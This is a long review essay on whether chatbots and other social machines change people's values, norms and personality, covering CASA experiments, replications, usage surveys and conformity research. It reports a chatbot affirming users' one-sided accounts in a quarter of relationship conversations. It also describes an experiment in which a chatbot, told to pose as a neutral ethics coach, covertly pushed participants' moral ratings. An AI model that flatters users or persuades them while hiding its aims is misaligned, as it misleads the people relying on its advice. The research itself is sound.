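# Machines as social actors: how artificial agents may change people's values, norms and personality

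## The argument that machines can shape people as companions do

A social actor is anything that people respond to with the rules they use for other people, whether or not it has a mind. The most familiar machines of this kind are now chatbots built on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Voice assistants and some robots are also social actors. Over time, human company changes what people value, what they expect of one another and how they behave. Researchers in sociology, psychology and computer science have begun to ask whether machines do the same.

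A woman who has quarrelled with her brother over who should look after their mother might type the day's events into a chatbot every evening for a year and ask what to do. The chatbot has only her account to go on, and it replies at once, patiently, and often in her favour. Few people would doubt that a friend who gave her advice every night for a year had changed her in some way, but the same claim about the chatbot is more contested.

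Milder versions of the case are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on roughly 639,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About 6% asked for personal guidance, and 12% of those, some 4,500 conversations, concerned relationships. In a quarter of the relationship conversations, Claude was sycophantic, meaning that it affirmed the user's views whether or not it had good reason to. Often it agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whether any of this changed anyone's mind.

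The argument that it could has five steps:

1. The people around a person partly form that person's values, norms and habits.
2. People respond to some machines as social partners.
3. Such machines now have a regular place among many people's contacts.
4. So such machines can change people's values, norms and even personality.
5. A machine that only serves a person's present values therefore overlooks its own part in forming the next ones.

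Step 4 follows from the first three only if we assume that whatever makes human company influential is also present when the company is a machine. A friend's opinion may count because the friend will remember the conversation, might disapprove, and leads a life that others can watch and copy. A chatbot has only some of these features. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) warn more generally, in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, that a pattern familiar from human interaction may involve different processes when one party is artificial. For instance, people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

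### Five things that could change

Values, norms and personality are different outcomes, but researchers often measure one and draw conclusions about another. The woman could have changed in any of these ways during her year with the chatbot.

| Kind of change | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | A verdict on a single case | She decides that her brother was wrong to miss Sunday's visit |
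| Value | A lasting view of what is good or important, which guides many separate judgements | She comes to rank independence above family duty, and judges her friends' choices that way too |
| Norm | A shared expectation about how people should or do behave in a situation | She and her relatives come to expect a calm written message before any argument in person |
| Self-concept | How a person describes his or her own traits | She starts to call herself patient |
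| Personality trait | A relatively stable pattern in how a person thinks, feels and acts | She keeps her temper more often, at work as well as at home, and goes on doing so |

An experimenter can shift a person's judgement in ten minutes and record the shift with one question, but showing that the person's values have changed would require judgements on several different matters over time.

Self-concept and trait are the hardest pair to separate, because in the usual personality test people rate statements about themselves. Johannsen, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates*, point out that people make such ratings by comparing themselves with those around them, since there is no agreed threshold for counting as industrious. The woman might rate herself as more patient because she is, or because the chatbot keeps telling her so. She might even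 rate herself as less patient after a year with something that never loses its temper. The economists Shan and Zölitz (2023), in *Peers Affect Personality Development*, take the pragmatic view that because researchers always measure personality through questions about behaviour, a lasting change in that behaviour is by definition a change in personality. That is reasonable as long as the answers accurately reflect the behaviour, but it is less safe when one of the influences under study is a machine that comments on its user's character.

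### How people shape one another

The classic evidence for step 1 comes from Solomon Asch's experiments on judgement in the 1950s. Asch asked people to judge the length of a line after six confederates had given a wrong answer aloud. On average 35% of the real participants went along with an obvious error, according to *The power of social influence*, a 2023 replication and extension of the experiment. Some of them may have changed only what they said (public compliance) and not what they believed (private acceptance), and Asch's design does little to separate the two. *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (2018) reports that replications have had mixed results. It also cites a later experiment in which people's political attitudes changed after they met a group that unanimously opposed them, and stayed changed.

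Influence on personality is harder to show. Friends resemble one another, but this does not show that they influence each other, because people also choose friends who already resemble them. Researchers can address this problem by randomly assigning who spends time with whom. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so researchers can attribute a later systematic difference to the companions.

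In a study published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in January 2025, Shan and Zölitz randomly assigned 963 university students, mostly in their first semester, to study groups of four over five academic years. They tested the students' personality before the groups formed and again just before the final exam. They measured effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely scores spread around the average. Students whose groupmates scored one standard deviation higher in conscientiousness (roughly, being organised and diligent) became about 0.05 standard deviations more conscientious. The equivalent effect was 0.055 for competitiveness and 0.065 for openness to new experiences. Groupmates' extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism had no detectable effect. In follow-up surveys one to four years later, the effects on conscientiousness and competitiveness were still visible,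 but the effect on openness seemed to have faded.

The two economists publicly registered their experiment before it began. Preregistration means writing down the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, so that researchers cannot search the data for a striking result and then claim to have predicted it. Johannsen and colleagues, for example, preregistered the hypothesis that pupils in more open and more conscientious school classes would become more open and conscientious themselves, but did not find this. Among 5,470 German pupils tested in seventh and ninth grade, and another 788 in a second sample, traits were highly stable and classmates had no systematic influence on them. There were some signs that pupils in more open classes came to rate themselves as less open, as would happen if they compared themselves with their classmates.

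The two results are compatible. Four students who solve problem sets together interact more closely than a whole class does, and the German pupils were not randomly assigned to their classes. Still, the safest reading is that other people readily change someone's judgements but change their personality only slightly, for some traits and in some settings.

It is sensible to expect effects of about this size from machines. Psychologists often report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Suppose a year with a chatbot changed conscientiousness by a d of 0.05, about the size of the effect Shan and Zölitz found. A simple trial with two equal groups would need roughly 6,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. One group would have to use no AI, because people's answers also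 change over time and when they are asked the same questions repeatedly. A study of a few hundred users could therefore find no change in personality even if chatbots influenced people as much as fellow students do. If a study that small found a large change, the result would deserve some suspicion.

### How many people have such a machine among their contacts

Step 2 is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) thesis, which holds that people apply social rules to computers that give social cues, even when they know they are dealing with machines. Decades of experiments support it. Step 3 rests on a count that depends heavily on what qualifies as social use.

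On a narrow definition, few people use chatbots as companions. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that 49% used chatbots and 24% did so daily, but only 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Such use is more common among the young. In the same survey, one in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

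Surveys that use broader definitions find larger shares. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. This category includes people who use a chatbot only to amuse themselves. Even so, 31% of the group consider their chatbot a friend, 53% turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people, and most have kept up the relationship for a year or more. The centre's general poll, published in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), found that 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. That is well above Pew's figure from three months before. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of the gap, since growth can hardly explain all of it.

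British surveys have produced similar results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that 33% of 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 31% of weekly users sought personal or emotional support from language models at least occasionally, and that 20% of all respondents had tried an AI companion such as Replika. The 20% is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the online sample was unusually familiar with technology. In that sample, 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in another British survey the paper cites.

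Step 3 therefore holds in a limited form. Tens of millions of people sometimes discuss personal matters with a machine, but the woman who does so every evening belongs to a much smaller group, perhaps a few percent of adults.

### From contact to influence

Sociologists have gone furthest in treating machines as participants in society. Christakis (2019), in *How AI Will Rewire Us*, wrote of "a new class of social actors" that may change how loving, friendly or kind people are to one another as well as to the machines. He called these side effects social spillovers. He gave the example of a parent who hears a child bark orders at a voice assistant and worries that the child will talk to people the same way. He also cited experiments in his own laboratory, where a few programmed players changed how whole groups behaved. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024), in *Human-machine social systems*,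 called for a "new sociology of humans and machines" on the principle that the two form a single social system.

Tsvetkova's *Intelligent Machines Are Social Actors* uses a category wide enough to include robot vacuums and trading algorithms, because they take in information, make decisions and act in spaces that people share. A trading algorithm may well change a market, but it is hard to see how it could be a companion. The five-step argument needs only the machines that people treat as partners. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) makes the boldest claim about these machines, which is that habits formed with language models "do not stay on-screen" but spread from person to person.

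One way the argument could fail is that people's response to machines may be too shallow. Tsvetkova and colleagues review experiments in which people felt less gratitude, anger and pride towards machines than towards humans, cooperated with them less and exploited them more. If friends have influence because people don't want to disappoint them, a chatbot will have little. Yet the same review covers experiments in which people conformed to robots and followed unethical advice from AI, so machines can apparently change people's judgements without evoking much feeling. Shallow responses could also do harm. Tsvetkova predicts that people's weaker commitment to machines will carry over into how they treat one another and lower general trust.

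A related doubt is whether chatbots can change personality as peers do. In the study groups, only traits that predict good grades spread. Shan and Zölitz suggest that students adopt a trait when it is useful in their surroundings, with their peers acting as role models or applying pressure. A chatbot doesn't take exams or have to get up in the morning, so talking with one should do little for conscientiousness if the trait spreads by example, but could do quite a lot if it spreads through encouragement and reminders.

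Any effect may also fade, as the effect on openness seems to have done even after a semester among real people. For someone who consults the machine every evening, daily use renews the influence, so fading matters mainly for what remains once she stops.

People's human contacts may also influence them more than machines do. Among the AI companion users surveyed by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 59% would rather talk with friends or family and 11% with AI. Enock and Margetts found that 90% of respondents trusted friends and family at least somewhat on personal relationships, against 38% for language models. Most Americans who use chatbots told Pew Research Center that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships, though people whose views had drifted slowly would find this hard to notice. The influence of friends and family is probably the best reason to expect small effects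 on most people. It is a weaker reason for the 39% of companion users who have told AI things they would not tell anyone else, because no friend can give them a second opinion on those subjects.

### What the argument means for design

Developers generally try to build a system that serves what its user wants. If step 4 is right, the system's own earlier behaviour has partly shaped those wants. For this reason, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals, as a "non-stationary target".

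*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates this idea. Each simulated user holds a set of values, written as a list of numbers, and has a personal AI assistant that keeps a running estimate of them. Several forces change the user's values, including a pull towards the average values of the nearest neighbours in a social network, the user's own learning from feedback, and a pull towards the assistant's estimate. The parameter α controls how strongly the assistant influences the user, and λ controls how quickly the estimate catches up with changes in the user's values. When λ is low, the estimate becomes outdated, and the assistant pulls the user back towards earlier values.

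The modellers assumed that pull, so the simulation is no evidence that real assistants exert it. It does show that a machine could influence someone's values without having any of its own to promote. Suppose the woman's chatbot had recorded in January how much she resented her brother, and in June still fitted its advice to that resentment. By following her old values, it would make them harder for her to change.

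## Why people treat machines as social partners

A woman who has talked to a chatbot about a quarrel with her brother might thank it before she closes the window, even though she knows it won't mind if she doesn't. The "computers are social actors" (CASA) thesis explains her thanks as a response to a social cue. The machine gives a cue that until recently came only from people, such as language, turn-taking, a voice, or a role like adviser. The cue triggers a social rule, in this case that one thanks people for their help. She follows the rule even though, if asked, she would deny thinking that the machine has feelings.

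Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves developed the thesis at Stanford University in the 1990s. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, gave the broadest version of it, that "media equal real life". They argued that people evolved to respond to social behaviour quickly and without checking its source, a tendency they summed up as "When in doubt, treat it as human". Their reason was that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person.

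In its modest form, the thesis is that people sometimes apply social rules to machines. Reeves and Nass defended the stronger claim that everyone does so automatically, whatever their age or expertise, and keeps doing so as they gain experience with machines. Most of the problems in the later literature concern this stronger claim.

### The experiments of the 1990s

The Stanford researchers took published findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and repeated the experiments. Their best-known experiment used a finding about politeness: people judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for the evaluation than when a third party asks.

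Reeves and Nass describe an experiment with 22 experienced computer users. Each sat at a black-and-white machine that displayed only text and buttons. The program presented 20 facts about American life, tested the participant on them, marked the test, and displayed a message praising its own performance. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, while the other half did so on a second computer across the room. Those who stayed at the first computer gave higher ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly". Their ratings also varied less from person to person, as one would expect if politeness led critical participants to hold back. When the researchers explained what they had predicted, every participant denied having been polite to a computer.

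The result was the same when a paper questionnaire replaced the second computer, and again when the computers spoke. People were no more polite to computers that spoke than to computers that used text.

Nass, Steuer and Tauber first published the politeness effect in 1994. Heyselaar gives their figures in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). With ten students in each condition, the computer's average rating was 5.6 when students rated it on that same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. The test statistic implies a Cohen's d of roughly 1.6, twice the conventional threshold for a large effect.

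*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) went beyond ratings and measured how much work people would do for a computer. The 76 participants first searched for information on a computer that returned either very useful or mediocre results. They could then "help" a computer by comparing colours on its screen for as long as they liked. After useful results, people who stayed at the same computer averaged 11.0 comparisons, while those who moved to an identical one averaged 5.9. Those who stayed also made fewer mistakes. After mediocre results, people made more mistakes at the same computer than at another, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation. The published t-test on the number of comparisons implies an effect size (d) of about 4.7, which is implausibly large for any psychological effect, so the paper may contain a reporting error.

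*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) tested whether people are more influenced by a computer when they are on a team with it. In the experiment, 56 students ranked 12 items by their importance for survival in a desert, exchanged information with a computer, and then ranked the items again. The program based its own ranking on each student's, so that every student faced the same amount of disagreement. Half the students heard that they and "the blue computer" formed the blue team, but this label had no detectable effect. Independently of the label, half heard that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. These students felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions (d of roughly 0.9).

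Nass and colleagues concluded that people will readily form teams with computers. But a student who is evaluated together with a computer has a practical reason to take its suggestions seriously, even without feeling part of a team. The team label gave students no such reason and had no effect, although similar labels have worked between people.

Other experiments covered praise, gender and personality:

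- **Praise.** *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported that people found praise of a computer more valid and friendlier when it did not come from the computer itself. They also treated different voices as distinct agents.
- **Gender.** Nass, Moon and Green reported in 1997 that people found a computer tutor with a female voice more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice better on technical subjects.
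- **Personality.** Researchers made a program's text assertive or submissive and changed little else. People with dominant personalities preferred the assertive version.

*Machines and Mindlessness*, a 2000 review by Nass and Moon, reports that people who watched a television set labelled "specialist" thought its programmes were better than people who watched a "generalist" set did. This is somewhat weak evidence that people treat machines as social partners, since trusting a specialist label is not obviously a way of treating the television as a person.

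### Attempts to repeat them

In 2022, Heyselaar ran the first direct replication of the 1994 politeness experiment, with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The procedure followed the original scripts, including the facts about American teenagers and the program's praise for itself. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the same computer or a different one (d = −0.03), and the ratings varied equally in both conditions. By a rough calculation, these data are compatible with a true effect of up to about 0.3, far below the original 1.6.

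Heyselaar considers whether the old effect may have persisted undetected because participants were polite on both machines, as people now tend to assume that computers share data over a network. The averages fit this idea, since the rating on the same computer barely changed between 1994 and 2022 while the rating on the different computer rose by more than a point. But they would fit equally well if the Dutch students liked the tutor more than the Stanford students had.

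FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the politeness study that Nass, Moon and Carney published in 1999, and records it as failed. In that attempt, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) replaced the computer with Pepper, a humanoid robot that gestures and moves its head. At a military university in Munich, 107 students each talked with Pepper for about a minute and a half, on topics such as pets and favourite colours, while a hidden operator chose the robot's lines from a script. The students then rated Pepper and the conversation aloud, answering questions from Pepper itself, a smaller humanoid robot or a tablet computer.

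On a five-point scale, Pepper's likability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked the questions, 2.78 when the other robot did and 3.09 when the tablet did. For the quality of the conversation, the averages were 4.16, 4.13 and 4.36. None of the differences Leichtmann and Nitsch tested was statistically significant. The comparison between the two robots is less conclusive than the rest, because its margin of error includes both no effect and a large one. The chat may also have been too short and too pleasant for participants to have any criticism to hold back.

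Leichtmann and Nitsch also review earlier tests on other devices. Together with the two desktop experiments and their own, these give the following picture.

| Device | Participants | Were people kinder when the device asked about itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, 1994 | 20 | Yes (d about 1.6) |
| Desktop computers and websites | 72 | Not for computers; moderately for websites (d = 0.49) |
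| Life-sized virtual character | 63 | On one scale out of four (d = 0.66) |
| Smartphone | 108 | Not compared with another laboratory phone (d = 0.02); yes compared with the participant's own phone (d = 0.57) |
| Humanoid robot | 107 | No significant difference |
| Desktop computer, 2022 | 132 | No (d = −0.03) |

The sample sizes explain much of this pattern. With ten people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if d is above about 0.94. A study of that size can therefore report either a very large effect or no significant effect, even if the true effect is small, and journals have tended to publish the studies that found an effect. It is quite possible that people in 1994 were slightly polite to computers and that the experiment greatly exaggerated the size of the effect.

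Some of the other founding results have also held up poorly in later studies. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou (2024) adapted the gender experiment to a tutoring app with commercially available synthetic voices. People responded to the accent of the voice but not to its gender. Chiasson (2004), in a thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, tested praise, teams and politeness with children and found little evidence of social responses. This weakens the claim that such responses appear in every group, especially as children might have been expected to show them most readily. Heyselaar points out that the remaining founding experiments still need direct replications.

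### Habit, belief or the programmer

The reasons people respond socially to machines matter even if these responses are weaker than Reeves and Nass believed. If the woman thanks her chatbot out of habit, we can infer little about how important it is to her, but if she thinks it understands her, its opinion of her brother may influence her more. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, each of which leads to a different prediction.

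| Explanation | Why someone is polite to a machine | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mindless habit | A cue sets off a well-practised rule before the person has thought about it | Distraction strengthens the response and reflection weakens it |
| Deliberate anthropomorphism | The person chooses to treat the machine as human, perhaps for fun | The person can report doing so, and distraction weakens the response |
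| Perceived mind | The person believes, at least vaguely, that the machine thinks or feels | The response grows with the amount of mind that the person sees in the machine |
| Response to the programmer | The person has the machine's maker in mind | The response depends on who the person thinks made it |

Nass changed his mind about why people treat computers as social partners. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, an early seminar on the experiments, Nass (1992) presented them as showing that even people who know computers well anthropomorphise them. By 2000, Nass and Moon were arguing that mindless habit could explain the results, and that neither anthropomorphism nor intentional social behaviour could do so.

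The case for habit relied heavily on what participants said afterwards. According to Reeves and Nass, none of them reported playing make-believe, and none had thought about the programmer. But Reeves and Nass also insist that people cannot report why they respond socially to machines, and use this to dismiss the participants' denials of politeness. If people's accounts of their own motives are unreliable, their denial that they had a programmer in mind is weak evidence too. A better argument is that participants who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both. Politeness towards that person should then have carried over to the second machine, but in the original experiment it did not.

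Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the programmer explanation more directly. All participants had the same interaction with a computer, but some were told they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. If people normally think of the programmer, this instruction should make no difference. Later researchers cite the work as evidence that people can respond to a computer as a source in its own right. Still, people do give some thought to the humans behind a machine. When Leichtmann and Nitsch asked participants how much they had thought about "the human behind the machine", the average answer was 3.3 out of 5, but only 2.5 for the programmer specifically.

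Distracting people is a cleaner way to test whether they respond socially to machines out of habit, because it doesn't rely on their accounts of their own motives. In research E.-J. Lee published in 2010, people felt more drawn to a computer that flattered them than to one that made generic comments, but they also became suspicious of its claims and more likely to dismiss its answers. When they had to do a second task at the same time, the suspicion disappeared. This suggests that people can like a flattering machine without particular effort but need spare attention to doubt it. People who consult a chatbot while tired or upset may therefore be less likely to question its flattery.

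The evidence on perceived mind is thin. In an exploratory analysis, Leichtmann and Nitsch found that participants who saw more intention or emotion in the device that questioned them also rated the conversation slightly better. But the whole statistical model explained only 9% of the variation, and people may see more of a mind in a robot because they enjoyed talking to it. Some psychologists add that people can attribute a mind to a machine unconsciously. This would make the idea consistent with participants' denials, but it also makes perceived mind hard to distinguish from habit. An extension of CASA called "media are social actors" treats mindless and mindful anthropomorphism as complementary mechanisms. That is probably right as a description, but it would be more useful if it predicted when each mechanism operates.

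### Novelty, social cues and learned rules

Heyselaar argues that the replication failed because people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. In the early 1990s few people had used a computer that praised anyone, but by 2022 such computers were unremarkable. As evidence, Heyselaar notes that children at first learned more from robot tutors than from ordinary teaching, but that this advantage had shrunk after three weeks. If the explanation is correct, people will also stop treating chatbots as social actors, perhaps within a generation.

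The evidence that novelty leads people to treat machines socially is weaker than it looks. Heyselaar sorts earlier studies into successes with new devices, such as a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, and failures with familiar ones, such as a text-based chatbot in 2003. It is unclear why a chatbot would already be familiar in 2003 if a talking navigation system was still new two years later. In the Munich experiment, only 5 of the 107 participants had ever taken part in an experiment with a robot, so Pepper must have been new to nearly all of them, yet they showed no clear sign of politeness towards it.

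A rival proposal is that the effect depends on how social the device seems, so a face or a voice should produce a stronger response than plain text. Experiments have also given this little support. Voices did not strengthen the effect in the original politeness experiments, and Pepper's gestures and speech did not produce it in Munich. Leichtmann and Nitsch cite three survey experiments by Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger, each with more than 1,000 participants. Adding human features such as pictures or voices to a computerised interview had only one significant effect on how far people adjusted their answers to look good, and it was very small.

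More recent versions of the thesis no longer assume that people can only apply social rules learned from other people. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* summarises the main revision, by Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in which people with long experience of machines develop "human-media" scripts. These are social routines specific to machines, and when dealing with machines, people gradually use them in place of the routines they use with each other. For example, someone who would never ask a colleague to rewrite the same letter nine times without apologising might do so with a chatbot. That person is still following social habits, but ones learned from machines. Kaptelinin and Dalli (2025) go further and argue that the same device can be a social partner in one situation and a tool in another, depending on what the person is doing and expects.

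This revision can explain why a student in 2022 treats a desktop computer differently from a student in 1994, and why people can go on treating a familiar machine as a social actor. But it is harder to refute, because almost any behaviour could follow from some machine-specific script. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which rules people have learned for a given machine and compare newcomers with experienced users.

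### How far the thesis holds for conversational AI

A chatbot built on a large language model gives far richer cues than the machines at Stanford did. It responds to what the user wrote and can keep up a conversation for hours. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that, for this reason, CASA should apply to chatbots even if it no longer applies to desktop computers, and adds that chatbots are still an emerging technology. This expectation is reasonable, but the Munich result is a reason not to assume that richer cues bring stronger responses.

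The modest form of the thesis is in little doubt with chatbots. Many people ask them for personal advice, and some consider their chatbot a friend. Unlike the participants of the 1990s, these people don't deny that they treat a machine socially. Someone who openly calls a chatbot a friend is not just following a mindless habit. Politeness has also become harder to interpret. A user may write "please" because it seems to produce better answers, which would be a machine-specific script of the kind that Gambino, Fox and Ratan describe.

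People do not treat machines exactly as they treat one another. *One size fits all?* adapted a psychological test of consideration for others by making the other party a robot. Participants were less considerate towards robots than people are towards one another, even after the researchers had adjusted the setting and materials to suit a robot. The paper also cites economic games in which people cooperated less with robots than with humans. Yasseri and colleagues' warning about one-sided cooperation with machines is consistent with these results but hard to reconcile with the reciprocity that Fogg and Nass reported. However, most of this evidence concerns robots and simple programs, and how people treat a robot in a laboratory is a poor guide to how they treat a chatbot they have confided in for a year.

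The experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues reviewed suggest that people also tend to respond less emotionally to machines than to humans. This difference can depend only on what people believe they are interacting with. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) had people answer an interviewer that they believed to be either a human or a computer, and those who thought it was human showed more of the expressions and gestures that people direct at one another.

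Believing that they are dealing with a person rather than a machine may affect what people do later more than what they feel at the time. In a small experiment, 45 students played a virtual ball-tossing game in which the other players either included or ignored them. Being ignored hurt whether the students thought people or a program controlled the other players. But students who thought people had ignored them were later slower to help someone pick up a dropped pen than those who thought a program had. The sample is too small to settle the question, but if the pattern is general, a machine could produce a normal social reaction in the moment and have less effect on how people behave afterwards.

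People also tend to judge machines' errors more harshly than human errors, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Someone who watches a forecasting program make a mistake often loses confidence in it faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Forecasts have right answers, so the mistakes are easy to see. The woman has no comparable way to discover that her chatbot has misjudged her brother, so algorithm aversion protects her less than it would protect someone checking a sales forecast.

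### Politeness is not influence

The politeness experiment comes close to showing that machines do not influence people as other people do, although the founding experiments are often cited as evidence that they do. If the original interpretation is correct, the participants had formed a fairly critical opinion of the tutor and hid it while they sat at the same computer. They complied in public, as some of Asch's participants did, without changing their private opinion.

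The reciprocity experiment measured effort on a task that lasted a minute or two. Only the team experiment recorded a change of judgement. Students ranked items such as a flashlight and a bottle of salt tablets by usefulness, then revised their rankings towards the computer's. Later researchers have found that people will conform to robots, which is more relevant to whether machines change people's norms. But none of the Stanford experiments described here measured a value, a norm or a lasting trait. They also cannot show whether habits practised on machines carry over to people. That would be the reverse of CASA, and *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* says it is unclear whether it happens.

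The woman's nightly thanks are therefore weak evidence of how the chatbot affects her, because she learned to thank people long before she used it. To find out whether it has changed how she weighs her independence against her duty to her family, researchers would have to measure her views before and after she started using it, and compare her with similar people who had no chatbot.

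## How a machine's opinions and approval change moral judgement

A chatbot could change the woman's view of her brother in three ways. She might take its opinion as evidence, reasoning that it draws on far more writing about families than she will ever read. She might go along with it because disagreeing feels awkward. Or she might already think her brother behaved badly, and become surer because the chatbot approves of her view.

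*Moral conformity in a digital world* credits Deutsch and Gerrard (1955) with distinguishing informational from normative conformity. In informational conformity, people who lack knowledge follow the group because they think it is an accurate guide to the situation, while in normative conformity they follow it because they want to be accepted. A machine's approval works differently, because it doesn't require the machine to disagree with the person. Someone who receives approval keeps the same opinion and holds it more firmly, so experiments that look for people giving up their opinions will miss this effect.

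### Information and fitting in

Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025) gives a clear example of the first route. On each of 300 trials, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall. They then saw an AI algorithm's answer and could change their own. They switched on about 33% of trials where the algorithm disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed. People gain little by pleasing an algorithm, so participants probably switched because they thought it might be right. The researchers had chosen a biased algorithm, and the participants' own judgements became more biased after they used it.

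Machines are less effective at making adults want to fit in. In 2018, Vollmer and colleagues repeated Asch's line experiment with a group of small humanoid robots in place of the human confederates. Children aged seven to nine often repeated the robots' wrong answers, but adults did not. The correct answers were obvious, so the robots' answers added no useful information, and the children seem to have conformed because of social pressure.

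Later reviews report similar but more mixed results. According to *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a 2026 paper on students who disagreed with a robot about mathematics, children under ten tend to conform to robots, while adults have resisted in many experiments. Researchers who separated two reasons for conforming found that people wanted to fit in with humans more than with machines, but took information from computers, robots and humans to a similar degree. *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* lists some experiments in which adults did conform to robots and treats the question as open.

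Several machines together may have more influence than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song and colleagues (2024) had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, and kept the content of the conversation the same. People who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree and moved further towards the agents' position. They heard no additional arguments, so they may have moved further because they wanted to fit in. They may also have treated each agent as a separate source of evidence, which would be the information route again. Treating the agents as separate sources would usually be a mistake, because agents that run on the same language model are hardly independent.

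Information is therefore the more likely of the two routes for an adult who consults a single chatbot in private. But the woman's question about her brother may not have a right answer, unlike a question about line lengths.

### An experiment on moral judgement

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgements. The 53 participants were recruited through the University of Hong Kong and had an average age of 23. In each of eight rounds, they read one sentence about a wrong, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. They rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same case again.

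The chatbot discussed the case in four of the rounds and made small talk in the other four, for instance about whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases a third time.

When the chatbot discussed a case, it had to argue for leniency if the participant's first rating was above 5, for example by pointing to the pressure the wrongdoer was under or the chance of putting things right. If the rating was below 5, it had to argue for strictness by emphasising foreseeable harm and the people affected. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach and told it to use questions and comparisons and not to reveal which way it was pushing.

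All 47 people had at least one case on which the chatbot argued for leniency, but only 26 also had one on which it argued for strictness. The average ratings of immorality were:

| Cases | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | the same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | all 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
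| Small talk | all 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both pushes moved ratings in the intended direction, the push towards strictness by more than a point and the push towards leniency by about half a point or less.

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, so regression to the mean would move ratings in the same direction as successful persuasion. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people repeat them, because they were extreme partly by chance. The average for the small-talk cases does not show this effect, because those cases include both high and low first ratings, whose movements cancel out.

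Teng and colleagues say they ruled out this explanation. In a supplementary analysis, they split the small-talk cases by starting point and compared them with persuaded cases that had started from the same point. Over the few minutes of a conversation, the small-talk ratings did not change, while the persuaded ratings shifted towards both leniency and strictness. The statistical evidence is modest for leniency (p = 0.045) and stronger for strictness (p = 0.008), so the immediate effect is probably real.

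It is less certain that the effect lasted. Over the following two weeks, ratings of the small-talk cases that had started above 5 also showed a statistically significant fall, while ratings of the persuaded cases stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference between the two sets was shrinking. Measuring how much of the persuasion remained would require comparing the total change from the first rating to the third in both sets, but the published analysis tests only the two stages separately.

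The paper also describes the effect as growing over the two weeks. The effect sizes increased, but the second and third ratings did not differ significantly in either direction, so there is no good evidence that the effect grew.

The control conversations were also a problem because they were about unrelated topics. Someone who spends five minutes thinking about a case may come to see it as less clear-cut, even without any persuasion. A neutral discussion of the same case would have been a better control. Alternatively, the researchers could have randomized the direction of the push for each case, which would also have solved most of the problem with regression to the mean.

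Even if every change lasted, it is doubtful that the participants' values had changed. They rated the same eight sentences each time, and nobody tested whether a person who had become more lenient about the manager was also more lenient about favouritism in a school. Within the same hour, 26 of them became stricter about some cases and more lenient about others, depending on their initial ratings. Adopting a new value would be expected to shift related judgements in a consistent direction.

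Even the participants' views on punishment changed little. A modest overall shift had disappeared two weeks later, although by then people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness favoured somewhat harsher punishment. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to change ratings of immorality, not punishment. That is a fair explanation, but it suggests the chatbot's influence was narrow.

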